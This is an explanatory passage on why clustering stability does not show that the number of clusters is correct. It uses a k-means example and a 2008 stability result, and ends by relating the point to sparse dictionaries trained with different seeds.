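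For example, suppose the data has three equally large, tight groups at positions 0, 4 and 10 on a line, and the researcher asks for two clusters. Merging the first two groups puts their points 2 units from the shared centre, while merging the last two puts them 3 units away. Every large sample will therefore merge the first two, and the halves will agree perfectly even though two is the wrong number of clusters. If the three groups are instead at 0, 5 and 10, two is still the wrong number, but both mergers are equally good. Chance differences between the samples then determine which groups are merged, so the halves often disagree.

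Clustering can be stable even when the data has no clusters. If the points are spread evenly along a line, k-means with two clusters always cuts the line near the middle. *Relating Clustering Stability to Properties of Cluster Boundaries* (Ben-David and von Luxburg, 2008) showed that a clustering is stable if few points lie near its boundaries, but that a stable clustering can also have a boundary that runs through a dense region.

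The theorem assumes the method finds the best solution. Sparse dictionary training often fails to do so, which means different seeds can produce different dictionaries for a reason the theorem doesn't cover. The point about symmetry still applies to features that share a plane. A penalty that favours one pair of axes will make dictionaries from different seeds agree, whether or not the model uses those axes.
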